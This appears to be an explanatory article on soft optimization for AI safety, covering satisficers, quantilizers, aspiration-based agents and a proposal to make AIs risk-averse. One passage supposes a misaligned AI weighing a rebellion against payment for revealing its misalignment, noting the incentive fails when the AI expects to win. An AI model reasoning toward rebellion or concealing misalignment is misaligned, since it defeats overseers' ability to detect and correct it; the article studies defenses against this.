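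*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that satisficing can keep an agent from exploiting others or optimizing too hard by accident, but cannot stop others from exploiting it. The same seems true of quantilizing. A seller who knows how a purchasing agent scores offers can design overpriced offers that score in its top tenth, and if the seller floods the market with them, they will no longer be rare under the base distribution.

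*Aspiration-based* agents limit the result they aim for. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), designers specify a target range for one or more measures, and the agent tries to bring the expected total within it. Before each action, the agent shifts the range up or down, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what it could still achieve afterwards. For example, if a robot should collect 40 to 50 parcels but turning left would limit it to between 0 and 45, the target for that turn becomes 35 to 45. The robot then has to balance this against other actions to keep the overall average on target.

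A satisficer is the special case in which the top of the range is the highest total the agent could achieve. Because the range can shrink as the agent proceeds, even an agent that starts as a satisficer may later aim below the maximum. This addresses the problem of a satisficer making as many paperclips as physically possible. But the method has no base distribution to make unusual actions unlikely, so an agent could hit its parcel target in a way that no person would.

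The paper on aspirations went through peer review and appeared at a conference on algorithmic decision theory. Kosoy's extension and the work on soft optimization appeared only on forums, which may be one reason the papers on overoptimization don't discuss them.

### Is training one still an open problem?

In 2026, a reader asked about quantilizers in a comment on a Forethought newsletter article, which proposed that developers make AIs risk-averse. The reply was that quantilization is a cool idea, similar in spirit to the proposal, but that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

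The article's proposal relies on diminishing marginal utility. An AI that values each additional dollar less than the one before may prefer a guaranteed one million dollars to an even chance of three million. It might therefore accept payment for revealing that it is misaligned instead of gambling on a rebellion. Such an AI still maximizes expected utility, unlike a quantilizer. According to the article, the incentive fails for an AI that is nearly certain to win. A quantilizer's restraint depends only on how rare rebellion is under the base distribution, not on the odds of success.

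For short tasks, developers can pick at random from the best ten of 100 sampled answers without any training, so calling training an open problem is too pessimistic there. Long tasks are harder because 100 complete attempts at a month-long project would take 100 times as much work as one, and an attempt carried out in the real world could cause harm before anyone scored it.
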